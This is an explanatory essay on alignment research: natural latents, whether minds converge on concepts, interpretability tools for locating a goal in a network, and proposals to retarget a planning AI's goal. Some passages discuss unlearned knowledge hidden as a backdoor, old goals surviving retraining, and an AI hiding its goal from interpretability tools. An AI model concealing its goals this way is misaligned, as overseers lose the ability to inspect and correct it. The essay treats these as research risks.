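Mediation means that once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so Λ captures everything the two have in common. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so Λ contains only what they have in common.

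For example, suppose two photographs show a flower bed from opposite ends, and let D be whether the robot has driven across the bed. Each photograph shows any tracks the robot left, along with some fallen leaves that are unrelated to the leaves in the other. D is a natural latent because either photograph reveals it and the photographs have nothing else in common. Now suppose Alice's latent is D together with the leaves in the first photograph. It still satisfies mediation, but it isn't redundant, because the second photograph doesn't reveal those leaves.

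The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's latent is D, which equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given the value of Bob's latent, the photographs are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines D. Conversely, Bob could use either photograph as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that is a function of his in both cases must be redundant. For example, if Alice's latent includes the leaves in the first photograph and Bob uses the second photograph, she can't find those leaves anywhere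 in his model.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She can nearly always tell from the second batch whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, and it comes mainly from coins that are almost fair. The bias satisfies mediation, so the theorem guarantees that it determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

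### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the agents make the same predictions. The pointers dilemma begins with an AI that predicts better than people do, so the theorem applies only to parts of the world where the human model is about as good as the AI's. This usually excludes ghosts. For example, someone who attributes both the noises in the attic and the family's luck to an ancestor's mood will expect the noises and the luck to go together. The AI won't expect that, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the ancestor.

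The agents also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. For example, three single flips of a biased coin don't have one, because the bias explains what the flips have in common but can't be determined from just one of them.

Even when all the assumptions hold, "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" describes only how the information in the two latents is related. The function could be very complicated, and its inputs could be spread across Bob's whole network, so finding the right activations is a separate problem. Wentworth accepts this in *The Plan*, which lists among its open questions how minds represent natural latents, and describes the study of trained networks as much less advanced than the study of physical systems.

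### Do different minds converge in practice?

Wentworth and Lorell think everyday experience favours convergence. Children learn a new word from a few examples, which they could only do if they had already picked out the likely meanings. Artificial networks also seem to develop similar representations, and Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) is that these representations become more similar as the networks become more capable.

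The evidence for that hypothesis is now in dispute. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that a network's width and depth can inflate the resulting similarity scores. After a correction for this, networks still matched in which inputs they represented as close neighbours, but there was little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the signal, which leaves the question of overall convergence open.

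*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes in its summary of the dispute that, even among close neighbours, networks match in which inputs are near each other but not in how far apart those inputs are. Two networks might both place a trampled tulip next to a trampled rose but differ in how far they place either from a pruned one. A preference about damage depends on where the line between trampling and pruning falls.

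All these networks also learned from data that people produced. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that they are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on reality as such. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about minds in general, but the convergence is still fairly good news for someone who only wants an AI to have human concepts.

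A weaker rival to the natural abstraction hypothesis accounts for this dependence on circumstances. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), people and networks arrive at similar concepts because they faced similar pressures in a similar environment, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. Such agreement can be real and still break when conditions change. Image classifiers generally agree with people about photographs of apples, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a network classify an apple as a toaster.

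Fort and colleagues got classifiers to behave more like people by training them on each image at several resolutions at once. To make these networks mistake a cloud for a mountain, a search for changes to the image had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, which people can recognise as more mountain-like. So a network could learn the human-like concept, but whether it did depended on its design. This matters a great deal when the concept is used as a goal, because a system that plans also searches for whatever scores highest, and it may find cases where its concept differs from ours.

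One commenter replies that convergence shouldn't be fragile, because the pressures that matter most, to predict well and to use little memory and time, apply to every mind. That is plausible for gases, but in the apple example, good predictions on ordinary photographs weren't enough to produce the human concept.

### Cultures, weeds and honesty

Other critics point to differences among people. Languages divide up the colours differently, and rival schools within one academic field describe the same subject with different concepts, even though everyone has much the same kind of brain. Wentworth answers that people choose from a common stock of concepts. Islanders near the equator may never need the concept of snow, but if they acquire it, they will have the same concept as others, because there is no continuous range of slightly different snow-like concepts. On this view, a mind's needs and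 values influence which concepts it uses but not which ones are available. This seems right for snow but fits colours less well, since one can shift the boundary between blue and green by any amount.

Many things people value may be more like colours than like snow. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) points out that work on natural latents keeps using the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely deals with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It also finds that the existing work is too vague about how the mathematics applies to its examples. The post proposes a list of concepts for testing the theory, like the standard tests that programmers run on software. The list goes from balls, oranges and a box of gas, through dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. The constructions for each concept are still to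 come.

The comments on that post suggest that the harder items on the list will be very difficult. One commenter worries that chairs have nothing in common except that a person can sit on them, so that "chair" depends on what people need. Another gives the example of honesty. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as parties to a conversation. A far more capable AI might think of people as we think of ants, and its concept of honesty might then not apply to how it treats them. A third commenter observes that words like "honesty", "pest" and "contamination" include a judgement of good or bad.

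The robot's owner has the same difficulty with the word "weed". A dandelion is a weed only because someone doesn't want it there, so the robot can't learn from botany alone which plants it may flatten. Commenters on *The Plan* make a similar point about love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work and so come less naturally to an AI.

The best reply is that an AI can learn such a concept without sharing it. People are part of the world it has to predict. What they count as a weed affects gardens, shops and millions of sentences, so the AI has plenty of redundant information about the concept. A language model that couldn't tell what people call honest would be bad at predicting text.

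But this argument supports two concepts equally well. An AI that predicts people needs to know both what is honest and what seems honest to them, and the second may better predict what they write. The two differ only when people are wrong, as they were about the hidden genocide. Even if engineers found a clear representation that matched every human judgement of honesty they could collect, they would still have to work out which of the two concepts it represented.

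## Why are the relevant parts hard to find in a trained network?

Training reduces an error called the loss, which depends only on a network's outputs, not on what its internal activations represent. Two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if a person can interpret only one of them. Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, but that doesn't give any unit a meaning either. So engineers looking for the robot's concern about flower beds start with a long list of unlabeled numbers.

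### Different insides, same outputs

Linear layers show how much freedom this leaves. Take a network with two layers and no non-linear step between them. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights, the matrix W₁, and the second multiplies the result by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Now pick any invertible matrix M, which means that some other matrix M⁻¹ undoes its effect. Multiplying by M and then by M⁻¹ changes nothing, so

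W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁).

The right-hand side describes a second network, with first layer MW₁ and second layer W₂M⁻¹. It gives the same output as the first network for every input, but its middle activations are different.

For the delivery robot with w = 4, the input is (minutes, damage). In the simplest network, W₁ passes both numbers through unchanged and W₂ = (−1, −4). Let M have the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3), so its inverse has the rows (3, −2) and (−1, 1). The new network's middle units are a = minutes + 2 × damage and b = minutes + 3 × damage, and its output is a − 2b.

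| Route | Middle units, plain network | Middle units, new network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 5 and 1 | 7 and 8 | −9 |
| Road | 8 and 0 | 8 and 8 | −8 |

In the new network, unit a rises with damage and also raises the score. An engineer looking only at that unit would conclude that the robot prefers to flatten flowers. This M is one of infinitely many choices, and with 1,000 middle units it has a million entries to vary.

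Real networks put a non-linear step after most layers, which removes much of the freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with 0. If two units have the values 3 and −2, adding them and then applying ReLU gives 1, while applying ReLU first and then adding gives 3. So M can no longer mix units. It passes through ReLU unchanged on every possible input only if it does no more than reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, which the next layer then divides out. Each unit therefore stays separate from the others, which is a good reason to hope that single units mean something.

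Some freedom remains, though. Minutes and damage are never negative, so a and b aren't either, and the two robots would still agree on every real route if both had a ReLU added. A transformer's residual stream also has no ReLU applied to each entry separately.

### Shared units and spare copies

Transformer layers contain a block called an MLP, which reads the residual stream and computes activations for thousands of units, called neurons, through a non-linear step. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. If every neuron stood for one thing, people could write down what each one does. Researchers had given up on this approach because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). The famous example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

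The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose the robot's network has two activations to carry three signals. It can place their directions 120° apart:

- damage: (1, 0)
- bumps: (−0.5, 0.87)
- low battery: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads each signal by multiplying the activations by the signal's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. When only damage is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU correctly turns into 1, 0 and 0. When damage and bumps occur together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both signals look half as strong as they are. If all three occur at once, they cancel out. The scheme works well only if the signals rarely coincide. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, this is why a network can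 share space between rarely active features without losing performance. Larger networks have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces the interference.

The first of these two activations responds to all three signals (damage, bumps and battery), so someone searching the network can't single it out as "the damage unit". An edit along the damage direction also lowers the readings for bumps and for the battery.

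The connections between features can also mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even with a perfect list of features, each feature must write to and read from a residual stream with limited room. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them. An engineer who found such a weight between "damage" and "turn back" might mistake it for the preference, though it plays no part in what the robot does.

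A network may also hold more than one copy of a signal. Suppose two units both signal damage and the next layer uses whichever value is larger. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A maze-playing network had several such channels for the position of its goal. Several layers may also each contribute a little to one signal, and because the residual stream adds up their outputs, no single layer looks important.

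### Tools for reading activations

A probe is the simplest tool. Engineers run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, such as routes with a known amount of damage, and save the activations h from one layer. They fit a formula to part of this data, usually a linear one,

damage ≈ u · h + c,

and test it on the rest. If the predictions are good, the information is there and is easy to extract.

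A probe may recover information that the network doesn't use. In the six-weight robot with w = 0, the two middle activations were minutes + damage and minutes − damage. A probe with u = (½, −½) recovers the damage exactly on every route, yet the damage has no effect on the robot's choice, and it drives through the garden. Luo and colleagues used probes to find the same gap in language models between what a probe can recover and what the network uses. A probe can also pick up the wrong signal. If every garden in the data is bumpy, a probe that detects bumps will look like one that detects damage. When a probe fails, the network might still hold the information in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

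A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Researchers turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when they want a list of candidates instead. An SAE is a second network, trained to copy activations through a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input:

f = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Df + d

Training penalises the error in the copy, |h − ĥ|², and the total size of the entries of f. Each entry of f is one feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the original network. If the superposition hypothesis is right, this training should separate directions that share the same units. People or other language models then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a label for it.

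But the SAE's own loss rewards accurate copies and short lists, not finding the units that the original network computes with. SAEs trained on untrained networks with random weights can also produce features that look interpretable by common measures. The copy is also incomplete. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers made this hard to see by reporting the loss on a linear scale, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, although it wipes out far more of what the model has learned. Those figures are for the SAEs of 2024, but the general worry still applies, since a preference that affects few predictions could easily fall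 into the part that the copy misses.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they revealed details the model had inferred from context, such as a user's occupation. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

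### Tools for changing activations

To find out whether a network uses some information, engineers have to change it and watch what happens. Activation patching does this by mixing two runs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a version called Causal Tracing, which looks for the places where a language model holds a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
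2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word and one layer, overwrite the activations with those from the first run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

The tracing effect is

[p(restored) − p(noisy)] / [p(original) − p(noisy)].

For example, a restored probability of 0.462 gives an effect of 0.5. Hase and colleagues overwrote the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at once, because a single layer tends to have too little influence.

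Patching gives better evidence of use than a probe does, because it changes the output. But the result applies only to the prompts the engineers tried, and it doesn't show what else the patched activations carry. Spare copies can also distort the result, since restoring one of two copies may bring back the whole answer, while removing one may do nothing. And a run full of random noise can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

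### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether engineers can use tracing to choose where to make an edit, as people had widely assumed. They used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. The editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a false answer, such as the wrong country for Paris. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

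At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing predicted edit success poorly, partly because ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. ROME's high success rate is also a problem for using tracing to choose where to edit, because many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 still changed the answer.

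Hase and colleagues then tried four other kinds of edit. In one, they copied the conditions of tracing as closely as they could by adding noise to the input and editing the model to recover the true answer. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

A successful edit is poor evidence that engineers have found the part of a network that holds a preference. Information passes through many parts on its way to an output, and engineers can override it at most of them. For example, an engineer can keep a robot out of a garden by changing its map so that the garden appears to take 30 minutes to cross. This edit works every time, even though the preference is not in the map.

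Later work has found a closer connection, but only by looking at smaller parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) traced facts to individual neurons in open models. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the facts were not in one place. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could tell where it came from. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained steering methods.

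The second study also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour in response to certain inputs. Training a model to have a new goal could similarly hide the old one, and tests of the model's ordinary behaviour wouldn't reveal that the old goal was still there.

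### How clean are single neurons?

These neuron studies are part of an argument that began in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find the original examples of superposition in Inception v1, argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence for it. One example seemed to show the network spreading its representation of a car over several unrelated dog neurons, to be recovered later. On re-examining it, Cammarata found that although researchers could read the car signal from that combination of neurons, nothing later in the network used it.

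The cat-and-car neuron has a simpler explanation too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, instead of the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

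For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many odd combinations can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

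*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had also already reported that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied some of the measurements behind Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. In a harder one, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable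 harm caused by switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. What a neuron added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

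*Media Monitor* reports three reasonable criticisms of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a big change to the overall picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models. With the rise in loss held at 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear label, nobody can follow 286,000 of them for a single token without a lot of automated help.

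In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both camps could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, because the need to save space is much greater there, but not in the neurons, because interference would cause too much noise. This fits the evidence well, since Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons write, while Turner and colleagues were concerned with the crowded stream that all the neurons write to. If Linsefors is right, neurons would be a better place than the stream to look for the robot's damage signal. A preference could still depend on a combination of many neurons, though, and Cammarata lists the importance of combinations as an open question.

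### Which part is the preference?

Even if engineers had an accurate description of every neuron, such as one for bumpy ground, one for crushed petals and one for the word "John", they would still have to work out which part is the preference. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent, whether a robot or a person. With black-box access, people can see what the agent does in any situation. With white-box access, they can see the whole algorithm and follow it step by step, but its parts aren't labeled. With structured white-box access, they also know what the parts are, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

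Many algorithms fit the same behaviour, and Armstrong thinks choosing the simplest one works well. But many sets of labels also fit the same algorithm, and choosing the simplest set can fail badly. For example, we could require that beliefs and preferences both take in observations and both feed the action selector. We could then swap the labels on any two modules that meet this description. We could also label two wires "beliefs" and "preferences" and call everything else the "action selector". This labelling is simpler than the sensible one because it needs no boundaries between modules.

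Even with the robot's program in front of us, we could say that the robot wants long, destructive trips, scored as minutes + 4 × damage, and always makes the worst choice available. The garden then scores 9 and the road 8, so the robot takes the road. The code and the robot's behaviour are equally consistent with the ordinary reading, that it wants short trips with little damage and always makes the best choice.

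To get further, people have to add assumptions about what preferences are like. Armstrong suggests that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so new observations should affect them less. One could add many more assumptions about humans, for example that a red face and shouting indicate anger. A few assumptions of this kind may be enough to sort an agent into plausible modules, but its beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even many examples won't separate them.

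In the comments on the post, one reader doubts that a preference has to be a distinct part of the network. It might instead be a function of many variables that only an observer computes, as the Sokoban network's preference for short routes seems to be. Another reader replies that the idea of a preference is useful because it makes behaviour easier to predict. When hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period, someone who knows that each team wants to score only has to update which goal each team is attacking, while someone who had only learned where the players skate would have to start again. An AI that also finds prediction easier this way might represent goals separately, but the readers agree that this needs experiments.

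### Tests for a claimed goal representation

The hockey example suggests one such experiment. Suppose an engineer says that a certain direction in the robot's network makes it protect flower beds. The engineer can test this by mirroring the map, so that the robot has to turn left instead of right to avoid the garden. If editing the direction changes how the robot treats gardens on both maps, the direction may be related to a goal. If the edit changes the robot's behavior only on the original map, the engineer has found a habit of turning right.

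The direction should also track damage itself rather than things that usually occur with it, so it should work on smooth lawns as well as bumpy ones, and when the camera can't see the flowers. Editing the signal should work both ways, so that weakening it makes the robot more careless, and should have more effect than edits of the same size elsewhere. The results of Hase and colleagues make that comparison essential, since we learn little about a location from an edit that would work almost anywhere.

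The robot's choices alone also don't show whether an edit changed its preferences or its beliefs. Doubling w from 4 to 8 should make the robot accept up to 8 minutes of delay for each unit of damage it avoids, but doubling the damage it expects would produce the same choices. The engineer therefore has to check the robot's forecasts separately. If the edit changed the preference, the robot still predicts one unit of damage in the garden and navigates as well as before.

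An edit's effect can depend on its strength and on the other edits applied with it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered language models towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third. So a direction that protects flower beds at one strength might do something else at twice that strength, or when combined with an edit for speed, and the engineer has to test the whole range of strengths and combinations that the robot will use.

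Last, the engineer should test whether anything remains of the old goal. This means looking for spare copies, removing the direction in all of them, and seeing whether the robot stops protecting flower beds. After changing the goal, the engineer should also try unusual routes and a little further training. If the old behaviour quickly returns, the edit only hid the old goal, as most of the unlearning methods seem to have done with the knowledge of hacking.

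## How could a goal be written into a system that plans?

Engineers who find a goal representation that passes these tests can try to replace the goal. In 2022, John Wentworth proposed a way to do this in a network that has learned by itself to search for plans. In 2023, Steven Byrnes proposed another for a system designed with a learned world model and a separate learned value function. In both proposals, people pick the new goal from concepts the system already has, so they don't need to teach it what the goal means.

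### Just Retarget the Search

People who propose alignment schemes often add that good interpretability tools would make the scheme work better. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that with good enough tools, people could set an AI's goal directly and skip the rest of the scheme. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search", and it rests on two assumptions:

- The natural abstraction hypothesis holds well enough that the AI has an internal concept of what people want it to pursue.
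- Training produces a general-purpose search process, which looks for plans to reach whatever goal it receives.

The engineers find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the goal of the search. To do this, they can change the connections or overwrite the activations that specify this goal.

Wentworth expects the details to take some work. The AI may have no single concept that matches the target, so the engineers would have to compose one from several, as people compose a sentence from words. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to compose than "human values". The engineers would also have to repeat the edit during training, starting while the search is only partly formed, so that the AI doesn't settle on a bad goal first.

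According to Wentworth, this method completely removes the inner alignment problem, because the engineers set the goal of the search themselves instead of hoping that training produces the right one. The outer alignment problem remains, because they still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and would at least want a target that fails gracefully. If either assumption is false, many rival schemes probably have serious problems too, and an AI without a general search may not be very dangerous.

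The claim about inner alignment is too strong. If engineers pick the delivery robot's signal for bumps when they mean damage, the robot still pursues a different objective from the one they intended. With retargeting, people no longer have to guess which goal training will produce, but they have to read the network correctly. That may well be easier, because they can test their reading before they rely on it. However, an AI that already has its own goal might learn to hide that goal from the tools used to read the network, which is a good reason to use them from the start of training.

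### Does a trained network contain a general search?

The main objection came from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the AIs people should worry about probably won't contain a search that anyone can retarget. Saying they will is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and Shah found the arguments for it weak. Search also takes a lot of computing. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it comes up with. Suppose the delivery robot considers ten routes, and the part that suggests them learned from the record with w = 0. If all ten cross a garden, changing the goal can only make the robot choose the route that does the least damage.

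Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing search as guess and check, which is only the crudest kind. Wentworth's follow-up post, *What’s General-Purpose Search*, defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that does well on it. For example, people with a full week and shops everywhere plan a grocery trip by finding a free hour first and then choosing a shop, rather than by listing whole plans and comparing them. Considering only the calendar gives them an easier problem, and solving it rules out most plans for the full problem.

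The route-finding algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") uses the same trick. It keeps a list of the squares it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest total:

total = steps taken so far + estimate of the steps left

Take a grid with 7 columns and 3 rows, on which a robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The robot stands at (3, 2), which means column 3 and row 2, and its target is (7, 2). Walls fill the squares (5, 1) and (5, 2). If we ignore the walls, the estimate is easy to compute:

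estimate = |column − target column| + |row − target row|

At the start, this estimate is 4, but the real distance is 6 because the robot has to go around the wall through row 3. An estimate that ignores obstacles can be too low but never too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest route.

| Square on the route | Steps taken | Estimate of steps left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
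| (4, 2) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (5, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (6, 3) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (6, 2) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (7, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The square (1, 2), two steps in the wrong direction, has a total of 2 + 6 = 8, so A* never continues from it.

To send the robot to (1, 1) instead, an engineer only has to change the two target coordinates. The estimate changes with them. If A* breaks ties in favour of the square that looks closer to the target, it examines three squares before reaching (1, 1). The same formula works for any target on the grid.

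Suppose the robot has made so many trips to (7, 2) that it has stored the exact distance there from every square. For that target, the stored table is better than the estimate because it takes the walls into account. But if an engineer changes the target to (1, 1) and leaves the table in place, A* examines all 18 other open squares before (1, 1). That square is 3 steps from the start and 9 steps from (7, 2), so its total is 12, the highest on the grid.

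Another commenter made this point about the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search with many shortcuts that are useful only for winning. Suppose someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any one time. The search would still work, but its methods for picking out promising moves would be useless. So would its endgame tables, which store the outcome of best play in positions with few pieces, and someone would probably have to recompute them from scratch.

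### Which shortcuts would training produce?

So retargeting depends on whether a trained network relies more on shortcuts like the distance formula or like the stored table. *What’s General-Purpose Search* argues that good shortcuts usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should look for a free hour first whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. Even stored solutions can be useful for many goals if they solve recurring problems, such as how to get to the airport.

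Wentworth also gives a reason why training would find a general search. A method that needs fewer weights leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to reach one of them. In a varied environment, one general search takes fewer weights than a separate trick for every task. A search that accepts any goal can also call itself on a subgoal. For example, to plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first search for a route to Sacramento.

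Shah argued that if the whole network were one A* search with a permanent goal, training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal, making it hard to retarget. If the search were instead a subroutine, another part of the network would supply its subgoals, and that part would matter more for alignment. Shah also asked why training wouldn't already have put "reward" in that part's place if engineers could replace it with a fixed goal without harming the AI.

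Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, and answered that engineers should change only the outermost call. The robot's top-level search would look for a way to deliver the parcel without damage, and could still start smaller searches for a way to the bridge. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in that case, but expected real systems to be much more specialised, with search playing a minor part.

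Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether a person's search could be fixed on a single target. Wentworth gives the example of a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, and argues that someone who can do all that must have some kind of general search. Wentworth thinks one could fix an adult's search on a single target with good enough tools, though the result would be very unlike a normal human. Shah expects this wouldn't work.

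The commenter who brought up Stockfish was more worried about competition. Specialised methods can be vastly faster, as a good sorting algorithm is vastly faster than shuffling a list until it happens to be in order. A retargeted AI might pursue human values about as clumsily as Stockfish would collect pawns, and lose to AIs that hadn't been retargeted. Another reader replied that people with such good tools could probably retarget all the AIs that matter, and Wentworth replied that highly specialised systems wouldn't be the dangerous ones.

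The chess transformer and the Sokoban network support Shah's view so far, since neither contains a search with a separate goal that someone could change. But each was trained on a single game, and Wentworth's argument predicts a general search only where training is varied. A language model that plans whatever its user asks is a better candidate. Its behaviour fits the definition of a general-purpose search, but we can't tell from that whether one part of the network does the searching or whether the goal enters at one place.

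Shah also preferred other schemes because they can use poor tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and even a tool that detects only a few topics would let one of them point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting needs much better tools. If engineers can read the goal of a search but can't rewrite it, they could instead change the training and start again until the right goal appears. This would still be guess-and-check, but they could see the result directly.

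### Byrnes's plan

Byrnes's plan doesn't need training to produce a search, because the programmers build one in. The plan is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above human level, and specifically for a hypothetical kind that learns roughly as a human brain does. Such an AI would use model-based reinforcement learning. Its world model would produce thoughts, including plans, its value function would score them, and the AI would act on the ones that score well. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) compares this plan with Wentworth's. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be in two separate learned structures, while Wentworth expects one big structure containing both. Engineers can build a search into a system by hand in several ways, and their choice affects how easily they can change its goal later.

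Byrnes explains the plan with a story about the moon. Someone hears a person they greatly admire say that the moon is wonderful, and this impresses them so much that their brain attaches a high value to the concept of the moon. Every thought that involves the moon then becomes more attractive. They may collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a trip there, and strongly oppose anyone who plans to blow it up, although nobody has rewarded them for doing so.

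Engineers would do the same to an AI with the concept of human flourishing:

1. Train the AI until it has the concept, which it needs anyway to understand what people mean by the words.
2. Find the activations that go with the concept, for example by recording what is active when people in videos talk about it.
3. Check what these activations stand for, by studying when they occur and what they connect to.
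4. Set their value very high, and perhaps set all other values to zero.
5. Limit later learning so that this value can't fade and no other value can catch up with it.

In Byrnes's simple model of the scoring, a thought is made of parts whose values add up:

score = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

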